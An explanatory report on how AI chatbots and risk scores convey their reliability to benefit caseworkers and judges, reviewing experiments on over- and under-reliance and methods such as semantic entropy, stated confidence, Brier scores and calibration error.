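# How AI systems should describe their own reliability to officials making high-stakes decisions

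## What officials need to know about an AI system's reliability

Caseworkers, clerks, adjudicators and judges now consult AI systems when handling benefits, claims and court cases. These officials make or prepare decisions about people, and they are not AI experts. Most of the systems they use are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on a very large amount of text to generate more text. The systems make mistakes, and their wrong answers read as smoothly as their right ones. A system's self-description is any information it gives users about its own accuracy, limits, uncertainty or proper use, such as a warning under the text box or a percentage beside an answer.

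Suppose a caseworker in California is helping a client with an application for SNAP (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, formerly called food stamps). The client takes taxis to medical appointments and wants to know whether the fares can be deducted from income, since a lower countable income can mean a larger benefit. The caseworker asks a chatbot, which replies in a fluent paragraph that transportation to medical appointments is deductible. While the client waits, the caseworker can either enter the deduction on the application or look up the rule first.

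*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) used this question in an experiment on chatbot advice with nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles, who help people apply but do not approve or deny claims. The right answer is yes for a senior or a legally disabled client and no for anyone else. Georgia's manual, which falls under the same federal regulation, sets the age at 60 and counts only costs above $35 a month (Georgia Division of Family and Children Services, *Excess Medical Deduction*, 2026). Connecticut allows the actual cost of a ride from someone outside the benefit group, or a federal mileage rate if a member of the group drives. The chatbot's paragraph is therefore correct for a client of 67 and wrong for a client of 40 without a disability, but a reader can't tell this from the wording.

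### What a self-description can convey

Four kinds of information would help the caseworker, and none can replace another: how often the chatbot answers this sort of question correctly, how confident it is in this answer, which facts are missing from the file, and what the chatbot is meant to be used for.

Officials first need to know a system's record, but a figure such as "85% accurate" means little unless they also know which task produced it. The Los Angeles experiment was inspired by a real chatbot made by Nava, a public benefit corporation that builds software for government. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, so when someone asks about taxi fares, the software fetches the relevant policy pages and the model bases its answer on them rather than on its training alone. Gosciak and colleagues ran it on their multiple-choice questions and found 85% of its answers correct.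 On 89 questions that they posed in two forms, it scored 85% when given options and 76% when it had to answer freely, as it does for caseworkers. The questions were hard because they came from federal data on errors in SNAP cases, so the chatbot might do better on everyday questions.

Confidence applies to a single answer. A chatbot that answers 85% of questions correctly might warrant 99% confidence on whether wages count as income and 60% on an unusual trust fund. A confidence display shows this in the interface as a number, a phrase such as "fairly sure" or a coloured mark.

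A system can have the rule exactly right and still lack necessary facts about the client. In the question bank of Gosciak and colleagues, the correct answer to 25 of the 770 questions depends on attributes such as age and disability. When such a fact is missing, it would be more useful for the chatbot to defer, which means declining to give a determination and asking the one question that would settle it: "Is anyone in the household 60 or over, or disabled?" This would convey the gap better than a display reading "60%". Choosing that question is hard for current systems, judging from *HoosierHelp* (2026), which tested AI agents, without officials, on matching people to social services. The agents seldom failed at operating the search tool. Their errors were concentrated in recording what the person needed and in making the final choice, and longer conversations did not reliably help.

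The other three are meaningful only within the limits of the tool's purpose. Nava's chatbot, for example, explains programme rules. A high score at explaining California's rules is not evidence that it can explain Georgia's or predict whether an agency will approve a particular claim.

### Where it can appear

An AI system's reliability can be described in the model's own answers, in the interface around them or in the supplier's documents, and different people control each. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) describes SNAP-LLM, a chatbot for benefit applicants. Its developers worked on the model's answers, giving it written instructions to acknowledge uncertainty and indicate when it lacked a definitive answer. They also included disclaimers, which are warnings that are the same for every answer, such as "this system can make mistakes". A caveat in the answer stays with it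 wherever someone pastes it, but the same process produces both the answer and the caveat, and either can be wrong.

Interface designers can add information without involving the model, for instance by printing a measured accuracy rate beside its text. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports an experiment on such additions, which it calls factuality indicators. Participants rated the accuracy of an example chatbot conversation and their trust in it, before and after learning the correct response. The sample was representative of US adults, so the experiment provides evidence about lay readers and only indirectly about officials.

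Suppliers' documents have room for the most detail, but the official using the system may never open them. They can also make a system look more reliable than the measurements show. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Nava's own case study by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, states that the chatbot "prevents hallucinations" (invented content) and answers "I don't know the answer" when a question falls outside its scope. Some of the same people measured the 85% and the 76%. The claim and the figures can both be correct, because a chatbot can stick to genuine policy pages and still apply them to the wrong client. But an agency manager who read only the case study could easily take "prevents hallucinations" to mean "does not get things wrong".

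Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that US federal agencies' paperwork lacked some of the required information on testing, impact, monitoring or appeals for more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses they had deployed in 2025.

### Relying on the right answers

This information should help officials follow the system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does with the advice. A clerk may distrust a system and use it anyway because nothing else is available. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, as when the caseworker enters the taxi deduction for the 40-year-old client. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. For example, the caseworker might refuse the deduction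 to the 67-year-old client because chatbots make things up.

Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves, is one cause of over-reliance. It can lead officials to overlook what a system leaves out as well as to accept bad advice. If a chatbot lists the deductions a client can claim but omits the medical one, a caseworker who would otherwise have thought of it may not ask about doctors' visits.

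Agreement with an AI system is a bad measure of success. Raees and Papangelis point out that a user who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well without ever telling a right answer from a wrong one. They reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance against the correctness of the advice. Attempts to improve reliance helped in seven studies, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices and only two tested people with expertise in the domain or in using AI, so the results are much better evidence about novices than about judges or caseworkers.

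Two properties of stated confidence matter for telling right answers from wrong ones, and readers often confuse them. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of right answers, so if a system is well calibrated, about 80 in 100 of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well a signal or a person separates right answers from wrong ones. A supervisor who reads ten draft decisions and picks out the two bad ones discriminates well, with or without using numbers.

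Two imaginary systems show the difference. Each answers 100 questions and gets 85 right.

| System | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| B | 95% | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| B | 45% | 20 | 9 | 11 |

Both systems are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the caseworker has time to look up 20 answers. System A gives no reason to check one answer over another, so the caseworker picks 20 at random and finds three of the 15 errors on average. With system B, the caseworker checks the 20 answers marked 45% and finds 11. An agency that printed "85%" under everything Nava's chatbot wrote would have built system A. The figure would be accurate, at least for questions like the test questions, and a manager could use it to decide whether to buy the tool, but it wouldn't help a caseworker find the errors.

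A system can also discriminate well but display the wrong probabilities. Suppose one sorts its answers exactly as B does but displays 99% and 90% instead of 95% and 45%. Someone who had studied its past performance could still use it, but an official who took the 90% at face value would let the 11 errors through.

### Why officials differ from other users

Someone who asks a chatbot about their own taxes sees its caveats, but when an official asks about a client's case, the client is affected by any mistake without seeing the screen, even from across the desk. The client may also have no decision to contest. The National Council on Aging reports an estimate that fewer than one in five older people on SNAP take the medical deduction, although many more would qualify. If a caseworker mistakenly tells a client that they don't qualify, and the client leaves the deduction off the form, they become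 one of the eligible people who don't claim it and have no refusal to appeal.

Challenging a formal decision takes work. In a 2026 case file from the West Virginia Office of Inspector General, the department's exhibits included the notice of decision, comments from its computer system, sections of the policy manual, and the appellant's prescriptions, appointments and medical mileage.

The official answers for the outcome. In interviews for *Judicial use of generative AI*, by a consortium of the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute, all 13 judges agreed that judges must remain "the deciders", however they use the technology. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, a survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), one federal judge wrote that publishing an opinion with invented citations would mean giving "serious consideration to resigning".

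Many offices lack the time to follow a warning that amounts to "verify everything". LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) summarises a 2025 survey of 443 state and local court staff, 48% of whom lacked the time to get their work done. Benefit agencies can fare worse. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) note that the share of unemployment payments made on time fell from 90% to 52% during the pandemic.

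Officials also differ in how well they can check an AI's answers. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that several of the 13 judges likened generative AI to an intern and gave it only questions whose general answer they already knew. A nonprofit caseworker who covers a dozen benefit programmes uses the chatbot for the unfamiliar ones, and Gosciak and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between how accurate caseworkers thought their chatbot was and how accurate it was. Fabricated cases are easier to catch than misapplied rules, if someone looks. LawNext reports that a federal judge told the Northwestern University researchers behind the survey about a law clerk who finished a memo, then asked an AI for one on the same question and got a memo in which ten of the 11 cases were fake.

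### How many officials use AI

The best figures on judges come from that federal survey. In December 2025 Jaitley and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges in their study population, and 112 replied, including only six appeals judges. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool from a list in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The margin of error is about nine percentage points either way because so few judges replied, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. The results also depend on the wording of the question. While 38.4% had never used any listed tool, LawNext notes that 50.9% selected, on another question, that they do not use AI in their work. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Some 4.5% (about five judges) used AI to "inform decisions" and 1.8% (about two) used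 it to "make decisions".

The NCSC interviews with 13 judges in ten states cannot add to that estimate, because the consortium picked the judges as early adopters. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) covers state courts and has 116 respondents across all roles. An overwhelming majority use AI at work, mostly public tools such as ChatGPT, and about half of the judges and law clerks use it for legal research. Just over 10% say their court has built AI into its operations, and 39% say their court provides training. If those proportions are roughly right, most AI use in courts happens in products whose interface the court did not design and whose documents it did not negotiate. Courts therefore have little control over how these products describe themselves to staff.

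Federal agencies reported more than 3,600 AI uses for 2025, up 69% in a year. They classed 445 as high-impact, meaning they serve as the principal basis for an outcome. Brookings compiled the count from 41 agencies' own inventories and warns that offices are unsure what to report. Seventeen of the uses support service delivery and benefits processing at the Social Security Administration. The inventories do not show how many officials consult the listed systems or how often.

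In Nava's small pilot, Chen and colleagues split 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County into a group with access to the chatbot and a comparison group for 14 weeks. About 65% of those with access used it, entering an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. At that rate, a caseworker would see only a few wrong answers during the pilot, and would have to recognise them as wrong to learn anything from them.

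## How caseworkers and judges act on machine advice

Findings on how caseworkers and judges respond to machine advice seem to conflict. An experiment in Los Angeles tested whether caseworkers could recognise a chatbot's mistakes, and they often followed its wrong advice. In studies elsewhere, child welfare workers and judges mostly disregarded computer-generated risk scores. The tools in these studies came with little or no information about their own reliability, so the results show how officials treat machine advice before anyone adds a warning or a confidence display.

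### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Between May and July 2025, Gosciak and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers an online test of 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. The caseworkers averaged about four years' experience, and the researchers asked them not to use Google, a chatbot or any other help. Thirty-one worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The suggestions appeared gradually, as if a live model were writing them.

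The researchers had generated the suggestions in advance with two OpenAI models. With help from SNAP experts, they chose the most helpful correct suggestion for each question and, where the models had produced one, the most plausible wrong suggestion. This let them set how often each caseworker's chatbot was right, from 24 of the 45 questions (53%) to all 45. They assigned caseworkers to chatbots at random.

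| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% | – |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% | 8 |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% | 24 |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% | 27 |

Random guessing would have scored 20–25%, so the unaided caseworkers knew a fair amount about a difficult subject. Even the poor chatbots helped on average, but replacing a good chatbot with a nearly perfect one added only three points. Caseworkers' accuracy began to lag behind the chatbot's when the chatbot was about 80% accurate, and the gap was widest above 90%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers with the perfect chatbot could have scored 100% by copying it, but on hard questions they averaged 65%, still far above the 22% that unaided caseworkers scored. Only 17 people had a chatbot in the middle range, so the point where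 the curve flattens is uncertain.

Caseworkers' perceptions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its actual accuracy (0.04), so those with a perfect chatbot rated it about as highly as those whose chatbot was wrong on nearly half the questions. Caseworkers reported following about 70% of suggestions, and agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality or over the course of the test. Those who had agreed more often earlier were more likely to agree again. Gosciak and colleagues conclude that agreement depended mainly on a person's general willingness to go along with the chatbot.

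Caseworkers who thought highly of the chatbot scored better because following any of the chatbots more often tended to raise their accuracy, not because they judged the chatbot well. Even the worst chatbot was about as accurate as an unaided caseworker. Years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy. The suggestions saved almost no time, since the typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

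### How accurate a chatbot has to be

The averages don't show what happens when a suggestion is wrong. To measure that, Gosciak and colleagues examined the 35 questions on which at least some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. These were harder than the rest, and unaided caseworkers got 38% of them right. Accuracy rose to 72.9% with a correct suggestion and fell to 18.5% with a wrong one.

These figures show how accurate a chatbot must be to help caseworkers overall. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are right, a caseworker's expected accuracy is 72.9*p* + 18.5(1 − *p*). The chatbot helps when this exceeds 38, the accuracy without it, so *p* must exceed (38 − 18.5) ÷ (72.9 − 18.5), or about 0.36. A chatbot that is wrong on most of these questions can therefore still raise caseworkers' accuracy, because a right suggestion adds about 35 points and a wrong one subtracts fewer than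 20.

The same calculation for each level of difficulty gives very different answers.

| Questions | Number | Unaided | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |
| Easy | 4 | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

Most caseworkers already know the answers to easy questions, so a correct suggestion raises their accuracy by only ten points, while a wrong one lowers it by 45. At those rates, a chatbot has to be right about 82% of the time on easy questions to help more than it hurts. Nava's real chatbot scored 85% on multiple-choice questions and 76% on open ones, so it would be just above that threshold on one measure and below it on the other. Both scores are well above the threshold for hard questions. The chatbot may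 do better on questions that people find easy, but those are not always easy for a language model.

The 81% is a rough figure. It rests on four questions, which the researchers classed as easy because unaided caseworkers had done well on them. Some of that success was probably luck, which would make both the unaided score and the break-even point too high. A real chatbot's wrong answers would often be less plausible than the ones in the test and so do less damage, but its right answers would often be less helpful too. The general pattern, that a tool has to be more accurate to help an official who already knows more, is more certain than the exact numbers.

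The question-level figures also suggest that caseworkers would lose more accuracy from under-reliance than from over-reliance if a chatbot were right 85% of the time on questions like these 35. They would average about 65%, compared with about 91% if they accepted every right suggestion and used their own knowledge whenever a suggestion was wrong. Of that 26-point gap, 23 points come from right suggestions that caseworkers did not accept and three from wrong suggestions that replaced right answers. On easy questions the two are closer, with about 12 points lost to under-reliance and seven to over-reliance.

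Gosciak and colleagues also judge the unused correct suggestions to be the larger problem. Inattention may explain some of that loss, since 37% of the participants failed an attention check, although their accuracy was not significantly lower. A simple count of errors weights them all equally, but when a wrong suggestion replaces a caseworker's right answer, the chatbot has left the client worse off. An agency may find that error harder to defend than a missed improvement.

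### Officials who override a score

Automation bias first became well known from studies of aviation and healthcare. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for it in government. Participants played members of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance.

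Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The researchers made sure that the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so anyone who dismissed that teacher was following the score over the written evaluations.

Few participants followed the advice. In two experiments in early 2020, with 1,509 members of the public in total, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The task was realistic for these participants because Dutch school boards include lay volunteers, but they were not serving officials. In February 2021 the researchers repeated the exercise with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, and 4.8% followed the algorithm, compared with 8.6% for the consultants.

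This is good evidence that people do not defer blindly to a number when a written assessment beside it disagrees, but it does not show that they rely on scores well. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc define automation bias as following an algorithm more readily than a human expert, and the teachers were invented, so nobody can say which decision was right. The bare claim of 95% accuracy evidently did little to persuade participants. If they had taken it at face value, overriding the score nine times in ten would look more like under-reliance.

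Child welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, were just as hard to persuade in real cases. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings at which teams decided whether to investigate 207 reports of abuse or neglect. Some teams, picked at random, had access to a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. A score below 9 meant a chance of less than 5%, and a score of 20 meant 35%. The teams discussed each report before looking at the score.

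Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In both cases, the team had planned to take no further action but reconsidered. One case involved unexplained cuts on a child, and the other an allegation of sexual abuse. Across all the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions.

How a team treated a score depended largely on whether it matched their view. They never questioned a score that did. They dismissed mid-range scores as uninformative, and one caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score contradicted their view, they looked for reasons why the tool had gone wrong.

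Some of the caseworkers' reasons were sound. The tool used past records and left out the current report, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been injured. But other reasons were guesses. Caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool did not use those records. They had received three hours of training, although some admitted they had not read the materials. The screen showed how often children with each score were later removed from home, which would have explained what a 12 meant, but in the transcripts the caseworkers discussed only the score.

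The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the teams knew that researchers were recording them. But *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), a much larger study, also found small effects. It used about 130,000 records from a county in the western United States, where a software limitation let screening teams see a risk score in morning sessions but not in the afternoon. When teams could see the score, they took up fewer low-risk reports and sent more of those they did take up to a less intrusive form of assessment. Decisions on higher-risk reports did not change, and the effects weakened over time. Vaithianathan belongs to the research centre that helped to build Douglas County's tool, so the researchers had little reason to understate the effects.

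### Advice that fits a stereotype

Officials may also follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned, a tendency called selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this in one of their experiments with the public by giving the teacher with the lowest score either a typical Dutch surname or the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch citizens of Moroccan background. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed her in 12.3% of cases when she was called El Amrani and in 8.6% when she had a Dutch name.

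That difference is statistically weak because it passes the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that any effect will be in the expected direction. The algorithm also did not increase the effect of the name, which shifted decisions by one percentage point when the score came from the algorithm and by nearly seven when it came from consultants. The sample was too small, however, to show that these two effects differ.

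Among the civil servants the pattern reversed, with 5.0% dismissing the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.3% the one with the Dutch name. They answered only weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. A third of the civil servants named the scandal as an example of algorithm use in government, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it had made them alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have given the answers they thought proper, since the invitation came from a panel linked to the government. Either way, the result is weak evidence of how officials behave when no scandal is in the news.

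Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a 2018 study of Kentucky courts by Megan Stevenson, in which judges were more likely to accept a low risk score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a black one. Describing a tool's limits could make this worse by giving officials a respectable reason to reject results they dislike.

### Judges and pretrial risk scores

Many American courts use scores like Kentucky's when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A common one, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A local formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation.

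*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a random half of first hearings, the court commissioner (the judicial officer who decides on bail) saw the PSA's ratings and recommendation. Seeing them moved commissioners' decisions modestly towards the advice. Among defendants rated 5 out of 6 for new crime, commissioners released 45% without requiring money when they could see the rating and 58% when they could not.

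None of the outcomes the county had hoped to improve got better. About 28% of defendants committed a new offence when the commissioner had the PSA, compared with 27% when the commissioner did not. The researchers found no significant difference in missed hearings, days in jail or measures of racial fairness either.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data on 1,891 of these cases to test whether the PSA made decisions more accurate. Accuracy is hard to measure because when a court demands cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done without it. But because hearings were randomly assigned to include the PSA or not, the researchers could estimate the difference in error rates between the two groups. Commissioners agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they didn't, but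 their accuracy did not improve significantly. They were right to override the PSA often, since a court that always followed its recommendations would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than they did.

Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons why outcomes stayed the same. Defendants with high and low ratings went on to behave fairly similarly, so the PSA did not separate higher-risk from lower-risk defendants well in this county. Bail also seems to have deterred only about 5% of defendants from misconduct. No description of the tool could have made up for either problem, though the commissioners could have learned about the first from an honest one.

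*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial in Utah with 9,855 cases, in which judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The PSA was more lenient than these judges, whereas it had been harsher than the commissioners in Wisconsin. In 52.7% of all cases decided without the PSA, the judge set cash bail although the tool would have recommended release. That share fell to 46.1% when judges saw the recommendation. In both places, the PSA shifted only about six decisions in every hundred towards its advice.

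Individual judges differ widely from these averages. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) examines cases in which a tool recommended release. About 15% of judges followed the recommendation less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. The judges who followed it often released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did, and their defendants were no more likely to reoffend. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the judges who seldom followed the tool could release more people by following it more often, without reducing public safety.

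On that evidence, overriding the tool was under-reliance, whereas in Dane County it spared some defendants unnecessary bail.

### When officials stop using the tool

Officials can also reject advice by not asking for it. In the Nava pilot, Chen and colleagues found that caseworkers' use of the chatbot declined over the 14 weeks and varied from site to site. Offices that handle a quick succession of new clients used it more than those that manage cases over a long period. Of the respondents, 40% were willing to recommend it to colleagues. The chatbot gave citations with links to the original documents, so a lack of sources does not explain the decline. Some caseworkers may have lost confidence in it, and others may have had few questions that they couldn't answer themselves. Caseworkers who have stopped using the chatbot won't see the caveats in its answers.

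Risk scores can also lose influence over time. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the effects they measured were concentrated in the tool's early months. Stevenson found that releases in Kentucky rose when the state made risk assessment mandatory, but that most of the increase disappeared within a few years. A test that lasts an hour, or even a few weeks, could therefore mislead researchers about how officials will treat a tool once it is routine.

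### Why the findings differ

None of these studies varied the kind of tool, the official's expertise and the surrounding evidence one at a time, so the reasons for the conflicting results can only be inferred. The most plausible reason is that officials differed in what they could compare the advice with. In the Dutch experiments, they saw a written evaluation next to the score that contradicted it. In Douglas County, the team had read the report and reached a view before anyone opened the score. The Los Angeles caseworkers saw the suggestion along with the question and could compare it only with their own memory, because the researchers had asked them not to look anything up.

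The form of the advice probably matters as well. A score of 12 comes without reasons, and the Douglas County teams readily supplied their own for ignoring it. Chatbots explain their answers in fluent prose, and the Los Angeles researchers had picked the most plausible wrong explanations they could find. The two kinds of tool are also used for different questions. Whether taxi fares are deductible is a matter of rules, which a caseworker might reasonably expect a machine to get right, but child welfare workers regard it as their own job to judge whether a child is in danger.

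Limited expertise explains less than one might expect about why the Los Angeles caseworkers followed bad advice. They cover many programmes and know none of them deeply, whereas judges and child welfare workers are specialists. But wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers would have answered correctly without help. Knowing the answer did not give them enough confidence to reject a plausible alternative.

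The conflict is partly about definitions. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's test, automation bias means trusting a machine more than a person who gives the same advice. The Los Angeles experiment gave no group suggestions from a human colleague. Caseworkers might have followed a colleague's mistakes just as often, though that makes little difference to a client who gets the wrong answer.

It is also unclear whether officials will defer more as they get used to AI. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think they might, because pilots and clinicians learned to trust automation by working with reliable systems every day. The fading effects in Kentucky and the western county suggest the opposite. But those two cases, like all the studies here in which officials resisted advice, involved statistical scores. Only the Los Angeles experiment tested text from a language model, which is what most officials who consult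 AI now see. Its finding of substantial over-reliance therefore deserves more weight for chatbots than the reassuring results on scores.

### Two errors to correct at once

A self-description that changes only how much officials trust a tool overall will reduce one kind of error and increase the other. In the earlier example, the chatbot is right on 85% of questions like the 35 in Los Angeles, and caseworkers would average about 65% with it and 38% without it. If a warning led one in five caseworkers to ignore the chatbot completely, caseworkers would follow fewer wrong suggestions, but their average accuracy would fall to about 59%. Gosciak and colleagues also worry that warnings might reduce trust in accurate suggestions.

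Suppose instead that a reassuring message led one in five caseworkers to copy every suggestion. Average accuracy would rise to about 69%, but clients whose questions the chatbot got wrong would be more likely to receive a wrong answer, because some caseworkers would no longer catch the mistake. General caution improves accuracy only when the tool is below the break-even point, as a chatbot with 76% accuracy would be on the easy questions.

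An AI system can help officials both accept fewer wrong answers and reject fewer right ones only if it describes its reliability differently when it is right than when it is wrong. To do that, it needs some usable sign of which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

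## What a model can tell about its own chance of being right

Developers have five main ways to estimate the chance that a chatbot's answer is right. They can use the probabilities the model assigns to its words, check whether it gives the same answer when asked again, ask it how confident it is, train a second program to predict its mistakes, or count its right and wrong answers on similar cases. Researchers have mostly tested these methods without officials using the estimates. The results show how good the estimates are, but not whether they help anyone make better decisions.

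### Probabilities of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. When the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the probability of "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. Because the model already produces these probabilities, using them this way takes almost no extra computation. However, suppliers of commercial models often hide them.

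Written answers are harder to score because the same meaning can be worded in many ways. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example. A model might assign 45% to "urgent review" and 15% to "immediate escalation". If the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, the model might assign them 20% and 40%. The most likely phrase has changed, but the total probability of an answer meaning "urgent" is 60% both times.

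That total is the probability that the model will write something meaning "urgent", not the probability that the case is urgent. Dixon estimates the second probability by adjusting the totals using cases with known answers. In tests on financial text, probabilities derived from phrases were more reliable than the percentages the same models wrote. The order of the evidence in the prompt still affected the results. Dixon also warns that each new field needs its own validation. An adjustment fitted to market reports may not work for disability claims.

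### Agreement among repeated answers

If a chatbot answers the taxi question ten times and eight answers mean that the fares are deductible, its confidence by this method is 80%. The developer doesn't need access to the model's internal workings, but ten answers take about ten times as much computing as one, and another program has to identify which answers mean the same thing.

A common summary of the spread is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect invented content:

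*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the share of answers with meaning *c*. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.50 if they split eight to two, and 0.69 if they split five to five.

The method has shown promise on legal questions. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models from late 2024 a hundred everyday legal problems set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They collected ten responses to each, and lawyers checked the most frequent one. Error rates fell as agreement rose, with a rank correlation of −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. That correlation compares average error rates at different levels of agreement, so it overstates how well agreement separates individual right answers from wrong ones. For OpenAI's GPT-4o alone, the correlation was −0.60 and could have been due to chance.

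A model's repeated answers to a question can agree and still be wrong if it makes the same mistake every time. A chatbot that reads an outdated policy page may give ten identical wrong answers.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are well calibrated by this measure. Suppose a base model gives its most frequent answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Giving that answer less often could improve its predictions of the training text, so training tends to remove the gap. But this works only if the model can roughly predict which answer it will give. Step-by-step reasoning breaks the calibration, and so does the reinforcement learning that turns a base model into an assistant. Officials mostly use assistants, many of which reason before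 they answer.

### Stated confidence

Asking the model for a percentage is the easiest method and works with any chatbot, but the percentage is usually too high. In the question-answering tests in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. It gave almost every answer a confidence of 90% or more, so the figure was little help in finding the mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence levels.

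*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions, and the best calibrated, Claude Opus 4.6, was consistently underconfident. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. An agency that upgrades its chatbot therefore can't assume that the new confidence figures are better calibrated.

Asking a model "are you sure?" in the same conversation may not be a reliable check on its answer. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) cites evidence that a model becomes more confident in an answer when it can see that it already gave that answer.

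### Scoring the estimates

Two common scores measure how good confidence figures are. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over *N* answers, where *p* is the stated confidence in an answer and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect score is 0, and stating 50% every time gives 0.25.

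Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group. Suppose a chatbot answers ten invented benefit questions.

| Question about | Stated confidence | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages from a second job | 95% | Right | 0.0025 |
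| Rent | 95% | Right | 0.0025 |
| Proof of identity | 95% | Right | 0.0025 |
| A change of address | 95% | Right | 0.0025 |
| Taxi fares to the doctor | 95% | Wrong | 0.9025 |
| A student's eligibility | 75% | Right | 0.0625 |
| Self-employment costs | 75% | Right | 0.0625 |
| An insurance payment | 75% | Wrong | 0.5625 |
| A lodger's income | 55% | Right | 0.2025 |
| A family trust | 55% | Wrong | 0.3025 |

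The squared errors add up to 2.105, so the Brier score is about 0.21. The confident mistake about taxi fares accounts for 43% of the total.

Four of the five answers given at 95% confidence were right (80%), a gap of 15 points. Two of the three at 75% were right (67%), a gap of about eight points, and one of the two at 55% was right (50%), a gap of five. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size: (0.5 × 0.15) + (0.3 × 0.083) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.11. The stated confidence is therefore off by 11 percentage points on average.

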